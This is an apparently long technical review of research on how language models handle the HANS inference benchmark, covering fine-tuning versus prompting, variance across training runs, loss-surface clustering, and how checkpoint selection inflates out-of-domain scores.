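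These figures don't support Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning OPT-30B beats prompting it, both in-domain and on HANS. The HANS scores are level with MNLI examples and slightly favour prompting with RTE examples. In-domain, the prompted model averaged 71.4% on MNLI, while the fine-tuned model reached about 65%. On RTE the two were within about a point.

The conclusion probably rests on the paper's main plots, which use the checkpoint with the best HANS score from each fine-tuning run. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores gives fine-tuning an advantage over prompting, which has no checkpoints to choose from. But one real advantage of fine-tuning at this size is that it can use more examples than fit in a prompt.

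In the same experiment with Pythia models and RTE, fine-tuning had a lead over prompting of 2 points at 410 million parameters, 5 at 1.4 billion, none at 2.8 billion, 8 at 6.9 billion and 6 at 12 billion. This supports the OPT result for mid-sized models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether prompting catches up at 30 billion.

The published scores combine the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, so a prompted model's 50% could reflect a strong bias towards one answer or just guessing. Mosbach and colleagues didn't test corrections for such a bias, and they expect that anything that improves prompting would also improve fine-tuning, and vice versa.

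RoBERTa-large, a different kind of model, did better without fine-tuning. It scored 62.6% on HANS with a pattern and no examples, and 54.8% after few-shot fine-tuning. So when the two methods are compared on the same model, neither is better every time.

### A comparison from 2026

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on MNLI as the number of examples grew. This was true whether the test pairs came from the same genre as the examples or a different one, but a change of genre is much milder than the change HANS tests. The paper mainly compares the two methods on artificial languages, using 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

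Most of MNLI's shortcuts still work when the genre changes, which is probably why ESIM did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar genres. A model that had learned to associate word overlap with entailment would therefore benefit in both tests. The result shows that fine-tuning works better for learning MNLI, but it doesn't show how much the models rely on the heuristics.

Ghosh and colleagues are cautious about the MNLI results because Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than the other models with both methods, and they suspect that its pretraining data included MNLI. With the artificial languages, which cannot have been in any model's pretraining data, fine-tuning worked better than prompting on new strings from the training language, but the two methods did about equally well on related languages with altered grammar rules.

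Mosbach and colleagues also offer a reason why earlier studies disagree. Some of the studies that favoured prompting fine-tuned their models very briefly. Awadalla and colleagues, for example, trained for two to five epochs, while Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40. With a few dozen examples, five epochs may be only a handful of weight updates, so the result of a comparison can depend on how long the model was fine-tuned.

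### Examples from HANS and examples from MNLI

Prompted models have scored anywhere from chance to about 90% on HANS, partly because the examples in their prompts came from different sources. Si's and Mosbach's experiments used examples from another dataset, so HANS was an out-of-domain test. Other researchers put solved HANS items in the prompt. A model can learn from these what kind of sentence to expect and how often the answer is "non-entailment", so its score is closer to an in-domain one.

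The older Megatron-Turing model, with 530 billion parameters, depended heavily on the number of examples in the prompt. Smith and colleagues got 51.6% with no examples, which is barely above chance, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several.

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. All were base models, which have been pretrained but not taught to follow instructions. The prompt gave the premise, the hypothesis and two lettered options, and each model's answer was the letter it gave the higher probability.

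With no examples, all six models did poorly on HANS. Accuracy rose sharply with one example, improved little after three or four, and levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues plot the HANS scores without printing the numbers, and say only that the best models reach 80–90% on some of their five benchmarks. The answer options in their HANS prompt were "Entailment" and "Non-Entailment", and the solved examples also came from HANS, so the sharp rise after one example may largely reflect models learning the format.

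Madaan and colleagues also trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of text and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The smaller model never got above chance on HANS. The finished Llama 3.1 8B did better, so they infer that a model of this size improves fairly late in pretraining.

These two models also let them test whether high scores come from having seen the benchmarks before. They gave each test item a contamination score, the share of its tokens that lie in a run of eight tokens also found in the pretraining data. They then removed the items above a chosen score and calculated

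$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{accuracy on all items} - \text{accuracy on the remaining items}.$$

If a model had benefited from memorised items, removing them would lower its accuracy, and the estimated gain from memorisation would be positive. The contamination check flagged almost nothing in HANS. It flagged large parts of MNLI and SNLI, but removing them hardly changed the scores. Madaan and colleagues think the matches are mostly premises, which came from public text.

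The search didn't cover the pretraining data of Llama 3.1 and Mistral as released. A run of eight tokens is also longer than many HANS sentences, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer", so the search could miss a copy of an item in a different layout.

### What a few MNLI examples do to the two halves

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that prompted models can follow the heuristics, and it reports the two halves of HANS separately. It tested eight chat models on 3,000 HANS items per heuristic, first with no examples and then with three random MNLI examples in the prompt. Each HANS score in the table is an average over the three heuristics.

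| Model | MNLI, no examples | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | MNLI, 3 examples | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.4% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 94.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 82.6% | 64.5% | 77.9% | 95.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.2% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 93.8% | 23.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 53.5% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 76.6% | 63.5% |
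| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 57.8% | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 98.2% | 16.3% | 59.1% | 92.4% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 70.1% | 37.3% | 40.2% | 58.6% | 56.0% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0% | 79.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 100% | 0% |

Three examples in the prompt made five of the eight models more likely to answer "entailment" on HANS. GPT-3.5 got better on MNLI but worse on HANS, where its accuracy on the non-entailment half fell from 61% to 24%. Utama and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, but here the weights did not change.

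With three examples, Llama 2 70B answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS item. It can't have been giving that answer to everything, since it got 58% of a balanced set of MNLI items right, and a constant answer would get about 33%. So something about the HANS items led it to answer "entailment", most likely their complete word overlap. ChatGLM3-6B had similar results on HANS, but its MNLI score of 35.6% suggests that it was answering "entailment" almost regardless of the question.

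Because there were only three examples, their labels and wording could matter a great deal. The effect also wasn't universal, since GPT-4 hardly changed and the two smaller Llama 2 models moved the other way. Overall HANS accuracy changed by less than five points for every model, so the examples mostly altered how readily the models answered "entailment" and had less effect on their ability to tell entailment from non-entailment.

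Yuan and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3.5 examples from HANS itself. The model then scored 83% on the entailment half and 61% on the non-entailment half, or 72% overall, compared with 63% with no examples and 59% with MNLI examples. Counting both halves, it did better with HANS examples than with none on all three heuristics, although Yuan and colleagues describe the result as still worse than using no examples.

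On question answering, Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 did equally well with examples from the test's own domain and from another, and they thought that examples might mainly tell the model what the task is. The HANS result also suggests that this may not apply to every task, since the source of the examples made a difference of 13 points.

### Overlap, subsequences and clauses

The stronger prompted models largely avoid the simplest error. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got every non-entailed lexical overlap item right and Gemini-Pro got 98%. These items include the sentences with subject and object swapped, all of which BERT got wrong in 2019.

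The models made more errors on the other two heuristics. On the non-entailment half, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 74% for subsequences and 80% for constituents, and Gemini-Pro's fell to under 50% for both. Llama 3 70B got 97% for lexical overlap, 40% for subsequences and only 11% for constituents. It usually got who did what to whom right, but it accepted most clauses copied whole from the premise, even when the premise didn't entail them. Mosbach and colleagues used only the lexical overlap items, so their comparison can't show whether prompting and fine-tuning differ on the two harder heuristics.

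Yuan and colleagues argue that larger models rely on shortcuts more. The larger Llama models did so on some groups of items, but not on HANS as a whole. Without examples, the three Llama 2 models scored 54%, 57% and 56% overall in order of size, and the two Llama 3 models both scored about 71%, so size made little difference in either family. Madaan and colleagues found that larger models did better, but they used base models and put solved HANS items in the prompt.

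### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, can make the model look much less dependent on the heuristics when only the non-entailment half is reported. With this instruction and no examples, Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 16% to 58% on that half but fell from 98% to 55% on the entailment half. The model lost its preference for "entailment", but its overall accuracy stayed at about 57%.

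Mistral-7B improved from 68% to 75% overall, and Llama 3 70B from 71% to 75%. GPT-4 stayed at about 90%, doing better on clauses and worse on subsequences. Gemini-Pro dropped from 74% to 70%.

The written reasoning sometimes contains the heuristic. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" restated the same idea, and called it an entailment. Writing out its reasoning lets a model take the sentence's structure into account, but doesn't ensure that it will.

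### The newest scores

Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o on HANS in 2025. It scored 82% both with no examples and with five solved HANS items in the prompt. The far smaller RoBERTa-large does about as well after training on all of MNLI, scoring 80–82% in experiments by Bhargava and colleagues.

GPT-4o scored 82% in Min and colleagues' test, below the roughly 90% that Yuan and colleagues found for the older GPT-4. The gap is probably due more to differences between the tests than between the models. Min and colleagues asked for "Yes" or "No" on all 30,000 items, while Yuan and colleagues offered three labels on 9,000. GPT-3.5's scores also vary, from 63% in Yuan's test to 75% in an earlier study that Min and colleagues cite. Differences of ten points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one prompted model is better than another.

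HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026, including those trained to reason at length before answering, are hard to find, if anyone has published them. The nearest evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested current models in November 2026 on new inference pairs written to avoid the usual cues. The models scored 93–98%, but the pairs weren't built to make word overlap misleading.

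## Why do runs with the same in-domain score differ on HANS?

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because some steps of the training are random. Their in-domain scores are usually almost the same, so many papers report a single run. But the two models can behave very differently on HANS.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training pairs, and the runs differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the pairs.

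On held-out MLNI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 72%. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong. In one of those 526, a man in the premise leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names.

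The HANS scores were much less uniform:

| HANS items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, lexical overlap | 93% | 96% | 98% | 1 |
| Entailed, subsequence | 98% | 99% | 100% | 0 |
| Entailed, constituent | 96% | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 |

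Some models were better than others at telling entailed lexical overlap items from non-entailed ones, so the spread on the non-entailed items can't just come from some models answering "entailment" more readily. The model that scored 55% on the non-entailed items still got at least 93% of the entailed ones right. It therefore scored at least 74% on the two kinds together and could often tell them apart. The model that scored 5% on the non-entailed items can't have scored more than about 52% on the two kinds together, so it could hardly tell them apart.

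A difference of 50 points between runs on the non-entailed lexical overlap items changes the overall HANS score by only about eight points, because these items make up a sixth of the test.

This wide spread also makes it unreliable to compare methods using single runs. When scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 17. A 17-point gap on these items between two methods, each run once, could therefore easily arise by chance.

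### Which constructions carried the spread

| Construction (non-entailed items) | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap* | | | |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| *Subsequence* | | | |
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | 0% | 12% | 35% |
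| *Constituent* | | | |
| Clause after "unless", "if" and similar words | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" | 2% | 17% | 42% |
| Clause joined by "or" | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Accuracy on four of the five lexical overlap constructions varies by about 60 points or more between runs. The first HANS paper reported 0% for BERT on the items with subject and object swapped, the bottom of this range. Another run might have scored 40% or 60%, which would have made BERT look much better at telling subjects from objects.

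Scores on the four constructions also rose and fell together across runs. Each construction's scores have a standard deviation between 14 and 18 points. If the scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 6. It is 12, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between constructions. So the runs seem to differ in something general, such as how much weight they give to sentence structure, rather than in their knowledge of particular constructions.

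The passive items may be an exception because of their word order. "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" have their main words in the same order, while in the other four constructions at least one word moves. A model that treats a change of order as evidence against entailment would get some items in those four constructions right and still accept the passives. But the models can't be using order alone, because all 100 also accepted nearly every entailed passive, where the order is reversed, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors".

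### Underspecification

A learning problem is underspecified when many solutions fit the training data about equally well. The training data then doesn't determine which solution a run reaches, and a test drawn from the same source can't show which one it reached.

For any two models A and B and any test set,

$$|\text{accuracy}(A) - \text{accuracy}(B)| \le P(A \text{ and } B \text{ give different answers}).$$

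Suppose runs A and B give different answers only on non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. By the original HANS count, such pairs are 0.07% of MNLI, which would be six or seven of the 9,815 held-out items. If A gets 5% of them right and B gets 55%, their MNLI scores differ by about three items, or 0.03 percentage points, but these pairs make up half of HANS.

The real models also differ in other ways, since any two disagree on about 7% of MNLI items, but these disagreements nearly cancel out in the total score.

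McCoy and colleagues explain the spread by the shape of the loss surface. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the model's weights, and training is like a walk downhill. They think this landscape has many low points and that nothing in a network like BERT favours one over another. The low point a run reaches is then essentially arbitrary, and a change in the head's starting weights or the order of the examples can easily lead to a different one.

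Researchers have suggested two remedies. One is to include more of the neglected constructions in the training data, so that fewer low points in the training loss correspond to models that ignore them. The other is to use models with stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others. People seem to have such preferences, since children who hear very different sentences still arrive at much the same grammar.

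Other researchers had already found similar spreads on artificial tasks. In one case, 50 copies of a network all scored above 99% on inputs like their training data, but anywhere from almost 0% to over 90% on new kinds of input. The designers of those tasks had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. MNLI has much the same effect because it happens to leave out most counterexamples to the word-overlap heuristic.

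### Interpolating between two models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these low points using the same 100 models. The method is to take two fine-tuned models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and mix them, weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_B$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. Each mixture is itself a model, so we can measure its loss. If the loss stays low all along the line, A and B lie in the same valley, or basin. If it rises in between, a ridge separates them.

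Juneja and colleagues began with the five models that scored best and the five that scored worst on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. They moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's, in steps of a tenth, and measured the MNLI loss on 512 held-out sentence pairs at each step. The loss stayed low between two good models or two bad ones, but usually rose between a good model and a bad one.

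The usual measure of such a ridge is the barrier height, the furthest that the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends:

$$\text{BH}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \Big[ L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\big) \Big]$$

The barrier height can miss a ridge between two models, because mixtures of them sometimes have a lower loss than either original. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends, falls to 0.40 a fifth of the way along, climbs to 0.48 in the middle, and falls to 0.40 again before the other end. The loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, even though there are two valleys with a ridge between them.

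Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

$$\text{CG}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\gamma, \beta \in [0,1]} \text{BH}(\theta_\gamma, \theta_\beta)$$

In the example, the stretch between the two dips starts and ends at 0.40 and reaches 0.48, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

### Two clusters

Juneja and colleagues calculated the convexity gap for all 4,950 pairs of the 100 models and used it as a distance between models. They then applied spectral clustering, which splits a set of points where the links between them are weakest. This produced one cluster of 88 models and another of 12.

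| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% ± 0.2 | 83.9% ± 0.2 |
| Accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items | 30.1% ± 11.0 | 9.6% ± 3.3 |

The smaller cluster is described as behaving like a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their arrangement. Models in the larger cluster take some account of sentence structure and tend to follow the constituent heuristic instead, and they made more errors than the others on the non-entailed constituent items.

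The models only roughly fit these descriptions. A pure bag-of-words model would accept every hypothesis in HANS and get 0% on the non-entailed constituent items. Models in the smaller cluster tend to do better than the rest on those items, though no model got more than 24%. Juneja and colleagues suspect that this reflects a failure to learn syntax rather than a better strategy, because models that did well on them tended to do worse on MNLI and most of the other tests. They call the larger cluster the generalising one, but its models still get most of the non-entailed lexical overlap items wrong.

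Based on the figures in the table, the difference between the two clusters' averages explains only about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap scores. Almost all of the remaining variance is within the larger cluster. A model's relative distance from the two cluster centres explains more, with an absolute correlation above 0.65 with its lexical overlap score. The correlation was 0.49 when Juneja and colleagues used barrier height instead of the convexity gap.

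The smaller cluster's MNLI accuracy is half a point lower, so one objection is that its models might just be worse. Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters overlap less on HANS. The best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on the HANS lexical overlap items, and only 1.0 below it on MNLI. But the gap between the two clusters' averages is larger on MNLI, at 2.5 standard deviations compared with 1.9 on the HANS items. The in-domain scores therefore did differ between the clusters, but by too little for anyone to notice in a single run.

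It's also unclear whether the ridges themselves matter, because plain distance between the models' weights gave equally distinct clusters and predicted the HANS results well.

Curved paths that go around the ridges provide better evidence for underspecification. Juneja and colleagues found such paths from a bad model to a good one, along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant while the loss on the lexical overlap items rose to a peak. So many models between the two are about as good on MNLI but rely heavily on word overlap, and a low training loss does not rule them out.

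### Do models change cluster during training?

More training may not move a model out of the bag-of-words cluster. Juneja and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT at three points while they were being trained to recognise duplicate questions. These models also fell into two clusters. Those near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, while those close to the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. If MNLI models behave the same way, one could tell quite early in a run which heuristic the model will end up with.

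The clusters depend on the model and the training method. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on the lexical overlap items and showed no clear clusters. BERT's clusters also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier head by itself before training the whole network. The loss for the head alone has a single basin, so all runs should reach nearly the same head before BERT's own weights start to change. This suggests that the random initial head is a large part of why runs end up in different basins. However, the HANS scores shifted only slightly, so BERT still relied on word overlap.

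### Sharpness

Juneja and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss surface around a model predicted its lexical overlap score poorly, and much less well than the model's cluster did. Sharpness is the opposite of flatness, and a popular idea in machine learning is that models generalise better in flat parts of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

Their measure has a known weakness. In many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing any output, yet the measured sharpness changes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used a version that avoids this by letting each weight move only in proportion to its own size:

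$$S(w) = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} L(w + \delta) - L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for the changes to them, and $\rho$ for the largest change allowed, which was 0.05% of each weight in their main BERT test. They averaged the result over small batches of training examples.

They applied it to 50 of the same 100 BERT models and compared sharpness with the error rates on MNLI and on three groups of HANS items. The rank correlation was never above 0.04, and in some cases it was slightly negative. If you pick two of the models at random, the sharper one therefore has the higher error rate at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

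In experiments with image models, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness varied mostly with training settings such as the learning rate. The 100 BERT models all had the same settings, which may be one reason sharpness was so uninformative about them.

### Where in the network the models differ

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examines the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. It joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another and measures the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. If the combined model is still accurate, the upper layers can use what the other model's lower layers produce.

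Joining two models early in the network hardly lowered accuracy for any pair. When more than 75% of the layers came from the lower model, which in BERT-base means a join after the ninth of 12 layers, combining a good model with a bad one lowered accuracy considerably. Combining two good models or two bad ones still barely lowered it.

The early-layer result means little on its own, since all the models started from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning may have changed the lower layers very little. The late-layer result is more informative, because two models from the same group remained compatible and two from different groups did not. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build similar features at first and diverge in the final layers. This fits the earlier suggestion that BERT still represents who did what to whom and that fine-tuning mainly affects whether it uses that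 information. The experiment leaves out the 80 models in the middle, so it can't show whether the change is gradual.

### Small samples and the choice of examples

The 100 BERT models were all fine-tuned on the same 392,702 pairs. In few-shot fine-tuning, each run usually gets its own small sample, so the evidence about word overlap in its training data, if there is any, also varies by chance.

One source of randomness disappears, though, because pattern-based fine-tuning has no random head. (LoRA does add some random starting weights of its own.)

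In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach and colleagues report large variation between their ten data seeds, both in-domain and on HANS. They show the spread for fine-tuned models only in plots, but give some figures for prompting. With 16 MNLI examples in its prompt, OPT-30B averaged 56.7% on the lexical overlap items of HANS and reached 72.3% with the best set of examples. On MNLI, it averaged 71.4%, and its best result was 74.9%. Only four of the ten sets gave good results on HANS.

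Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so all these results come from the same point on the loss surface. Runs ending at different low points therefore can't be the only reason HANS scores vary more than in-domain scores. The examples in the prompt can also cause this difference, perhaps by changing how the model interprets the task.

The next table shows the spread over three fine-tuning runs with 128 training examples. Boglioni and colleagues report this spread as the number after ±.

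| Model | Trained on MNLI: spread on MNLI | Spread on HANS | Trained on SNLI: spread on SNLI | Spread on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| OPT-13B | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| OPT-30B | 5.9 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| OLMo2-32B | 12.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

After training on MNLI, the in-domain scores vary about as much as the HANS scores. Models learn the task better from some samples than from others, so a model that does badly on HANS may have learned little about inference in general. The results after training on SNLI are much more like those of the 100 BERT models. OPT-30B scored 96.1% on SNLI with a spread of 0.1 points, and 58.8% on HANS with a spread of 5.6.

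HANS scores also seem to vary more between runs after few-shot training than after training on the full data. The table of BERT results implies a standard deviation of less than four points for the overall HANS score, while the three larger OPT models and OLMo2-32B have spreads of six to eight points after training on 128 MNLI examples. This comparison is rough, because the models are different and a spread calculated from three runs is very uncertain. If these spreads are standard deviations, the true values could be half as large or several times larger.

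OPT-2.7B varies less on HANS than the larger OPT models, probably because all its runs stay close to 50%, which leaves little room for them to differ. The same is true of BERT on the passive items, where no run succeeds.

### Swings within a run

With small samples, the HANS score can also change sharply during a single run. Mosbach and colleagues trained OPT-13B on 128 examples with three data seeds and tested it repeatedly. (The training data is MNLI according to the paper's text but RTE according to a caption.) In some runs, accuracy on HANS changed dramatically after about 75 of the 160 updates. Their plots for other OPT models also show large variation. They describe the models as changing their generalisation strategy during fine-tuning. A run's published score can therefore depend heavily on which checkpoint the researchers keep.

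The lexical overlap group has 10,000 items, so chance should move the score by only about half a point, which is too little to explain swings like these. But the items come from ten templates, and sentences from the same template are very similar. If a model's probability for "Yes" is close to 50% on a whole template, a small update can flip hundreds of answers. Some of these large swings may therefore reflect small changes in the model.

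In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues found the same oscillations in OPT on HANS and other out-of-domain tests, while OLMo2's scores stayed relatively stable throughout training. Both patterns held for the smaller models as well as for OPT-30B and OLMo2-32B, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

They don't offer a reason for the difference. For the two smaller OLMo2 models, it may partly be because they had learned less of the task, at least after MNLI training, where they reached only 75% and 61%. That can't be the reason for OLMo2-32B, which reached 87%. Pretraining may also contribute, because OLMo2 is a newer family trained on far more text than OPT. RoBERTa also had more pretraining than BERT, and it didn't form clear clusters. Nobody has tested whether the OLMo2 and RoBERTa results have the same cause.

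Runs can end with different HANS scores even when the score is steady within each run. OLMo2-32B's score is steady, but after training on 128 MNLI examples it varied by 7.4 points between runs.

### Which explanations hold for small samples

Underspecification is at least as plausible an explanation with 128 training examples as with 392,702, because fewer examples rule out fewer solutions. The SNLI results for OPT-30B fit this explanation. A stricter test would keep the sample fixed and change only the order of the examples, to separate the effect of the data from that of the training process. The few-shot studies of OPT and OLMo2 don't include this test.

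The two clusters are less certain to carry over. Mosbach and colleagues cite Juneja and colleagues but leave the link between the loss surface and HANS to future research, and Boglioni and colleagues don't examine the loss surface either. The late swings in OPT also seem to conflict with the finding that models settle deeper into their cluster as they train.

The training schedules might explain the conflict. The BERT runs took roughly 37,000 updates, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, gradually fell towards zero. Mosbach and colleagues made at most 160 updates and kept the learning rate constant after the first tenth of the run. Their updates were still full-sized at the end, so the models' weights were less likely to settle. Repeating the OPT runs with a falling learning rate would be an easy way to check this.

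So far, researchers have measured sharpness and run the layer-joining experiment only on BERT models trained on all of MNLI. The closest few-shot evidence on the role of the later layers comes from Utama and colleagues, who froze parts of RoBERTa-large. Freezing the lower half of the layers barely changed the HANS score, so training the upper half was enough for the model to pick up the heuristic. Freezing the lowest three quarters raised the score, but the model also learned much less of the task. It is therefore unclear whether the last quarter of the network, where the BERT models differed, has the same role when the training set is small.

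## How much does the choice of checkpoint change the out-of-domain score?

A fine-tuning run can produce many checkpoints, but researchers usually report the score of only one. HANS scores can swing sharply within a run, so the rule for picking the checkpoint can change the published score by several points. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach and colleagues applied three rules to the same runs:

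- **Best in-domain:** take the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out items from the training dataset.
- **Last:** take the checkpoint at the end of the run.
- **Best out-of-domain:** take the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on HANS itself.

The next table compares the first and third rules for OPT models fine-tuned on 16 examples. It gives average accuracy on the lexical overlap items of HANS. (As before, the averages combine published scores with published differences and may be off by a point.)

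| OPT model | Trained on MNLI: best in-domain | Best out-of-domain | Trained on RTE: best in-domain | Best out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 350M | 50% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| 1.3B | 52% | 55% | 52% | 53% |
| 2.7B | 51% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| 6.7B | 60% | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| 13B | 61% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| 30B | 57% | 67% | 59% | 66% |

When checkpoints are chosen by in-domain score, only the three largest models do clearly better than chance on HANS. When they are chosen by HANS score, the 2.7-billion-parameter model also does after RTE training. Seven of its ten runs then score at least as high on HANS as on RTE, partly because its RTE score falls. Its best checkpoints on HANS average about 58% on RTE, compared with about 64% for its best checkpoints on RTE. Choosing by HANS also lowers the other models' in-domain scores by two to five points.

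The rule also changes which model looks best. After MNLI training, OPT-30B does worse than the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models under the in-domain rule and better than both under the out-of-domain rule. Its runs evidently pass through checkpoints that do well on HANS, but selecting by in-domain accuracy misses them. The two smallest models gain almost nothing from the out-of-domain rule, probably because their scores never move far from 50%.

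The last checkpoint usually does poorly on HANS after training on MNLI, though some RTE runs end with a strong score. Choosing the last checkpoint is the only one of the three rules that needs no labelled data beyond the training examples. Mosbach and colleagues used the full validation set to find the best in-domain checkpoint, so selecting a checkpoint from a run trained on 16 MNLI pairs required thousands of other labelled pairs.

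### Which results use which rule

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* uses the checkpoint with the best HANS score in several plots, including those that compare prompting with fine-tuning, those that compare sample sizes, and those that compare a classifier head, a pattern and LoRA. According to the appendix, the opening plot does too. But the significance tests in the main text and the plot for Pythia models use the checkpoint with the best in-domain score. The caption of the opening plot cites the significance tests as support, even though they use different checkpoints from the plot.

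The choice of checkpoint can determine whether fine-tuning outperforms prompting. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuning has no lead when the checkpoint is chosen by in-domain performance, but it leads by eight points when the checkpoint is chosen by out-of-domain performance.

Boglioni and colleagues choose checkpoints by in-domain accuracy in all their tables, so their scores are comparable only with the in-domain columns above. Their score of 52.3% for OPT-30B after 32 MNLI examples is about five points below the 57% in the in-domain column and about 15 below the 67% in the out-of-domain column.

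In-domain accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour on HANS because it can stay almost flat while that behaviour changes, as it did when Bandel and colleagues trained models for longer. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely scores on different test sets followed each other during training. Scores on SNLI and the two MNLI test sets had rank correlations above 0.95 with each other, but low correlations with scores on challenge sets.

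### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose that ten checkpoints have HANS scores that vary around 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

$$55 + 1.54 \times 5 \approx 62.7$$

The winning checkpoint really is better at HANS, because the extra 7.7 points are too many to be luck in the choice of test items. The sampling error of a score near 50% on $N$ items is $\sqrt{0.25/N}$. For 10,000 items, that is the half a point mentioned earlier, a tenth of the spread between checkpoints.

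Real checkpoints are not independent, because neighbouring ones have similar weights, so the gain from picking the best one is smaller. If the ten vary only as much as five independent ones would, the expected best score is 60.8%.

The 62.7% is therefore what a run can reach at its best checkpoint. A user without labelled out-of-domain items can't tell which checkpoint is best, and should expect 55% if in-domain accuracy gives no hint. Averaging over ten data seeds doesn't remove the difference, because the average includes each run's best checkpoint score.

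In research on domain generalisation, which mostly concerns image models, choosing a model by its accuracy on the test domain is called oracle selection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) allows this with two limits. Researchers may evaluate each method on test-domain data only 20 times, once for each combination of training settings, and may not use that data to decide when to stop training. Picking the checkpoint with the best HANS score within a run would break the second limit.

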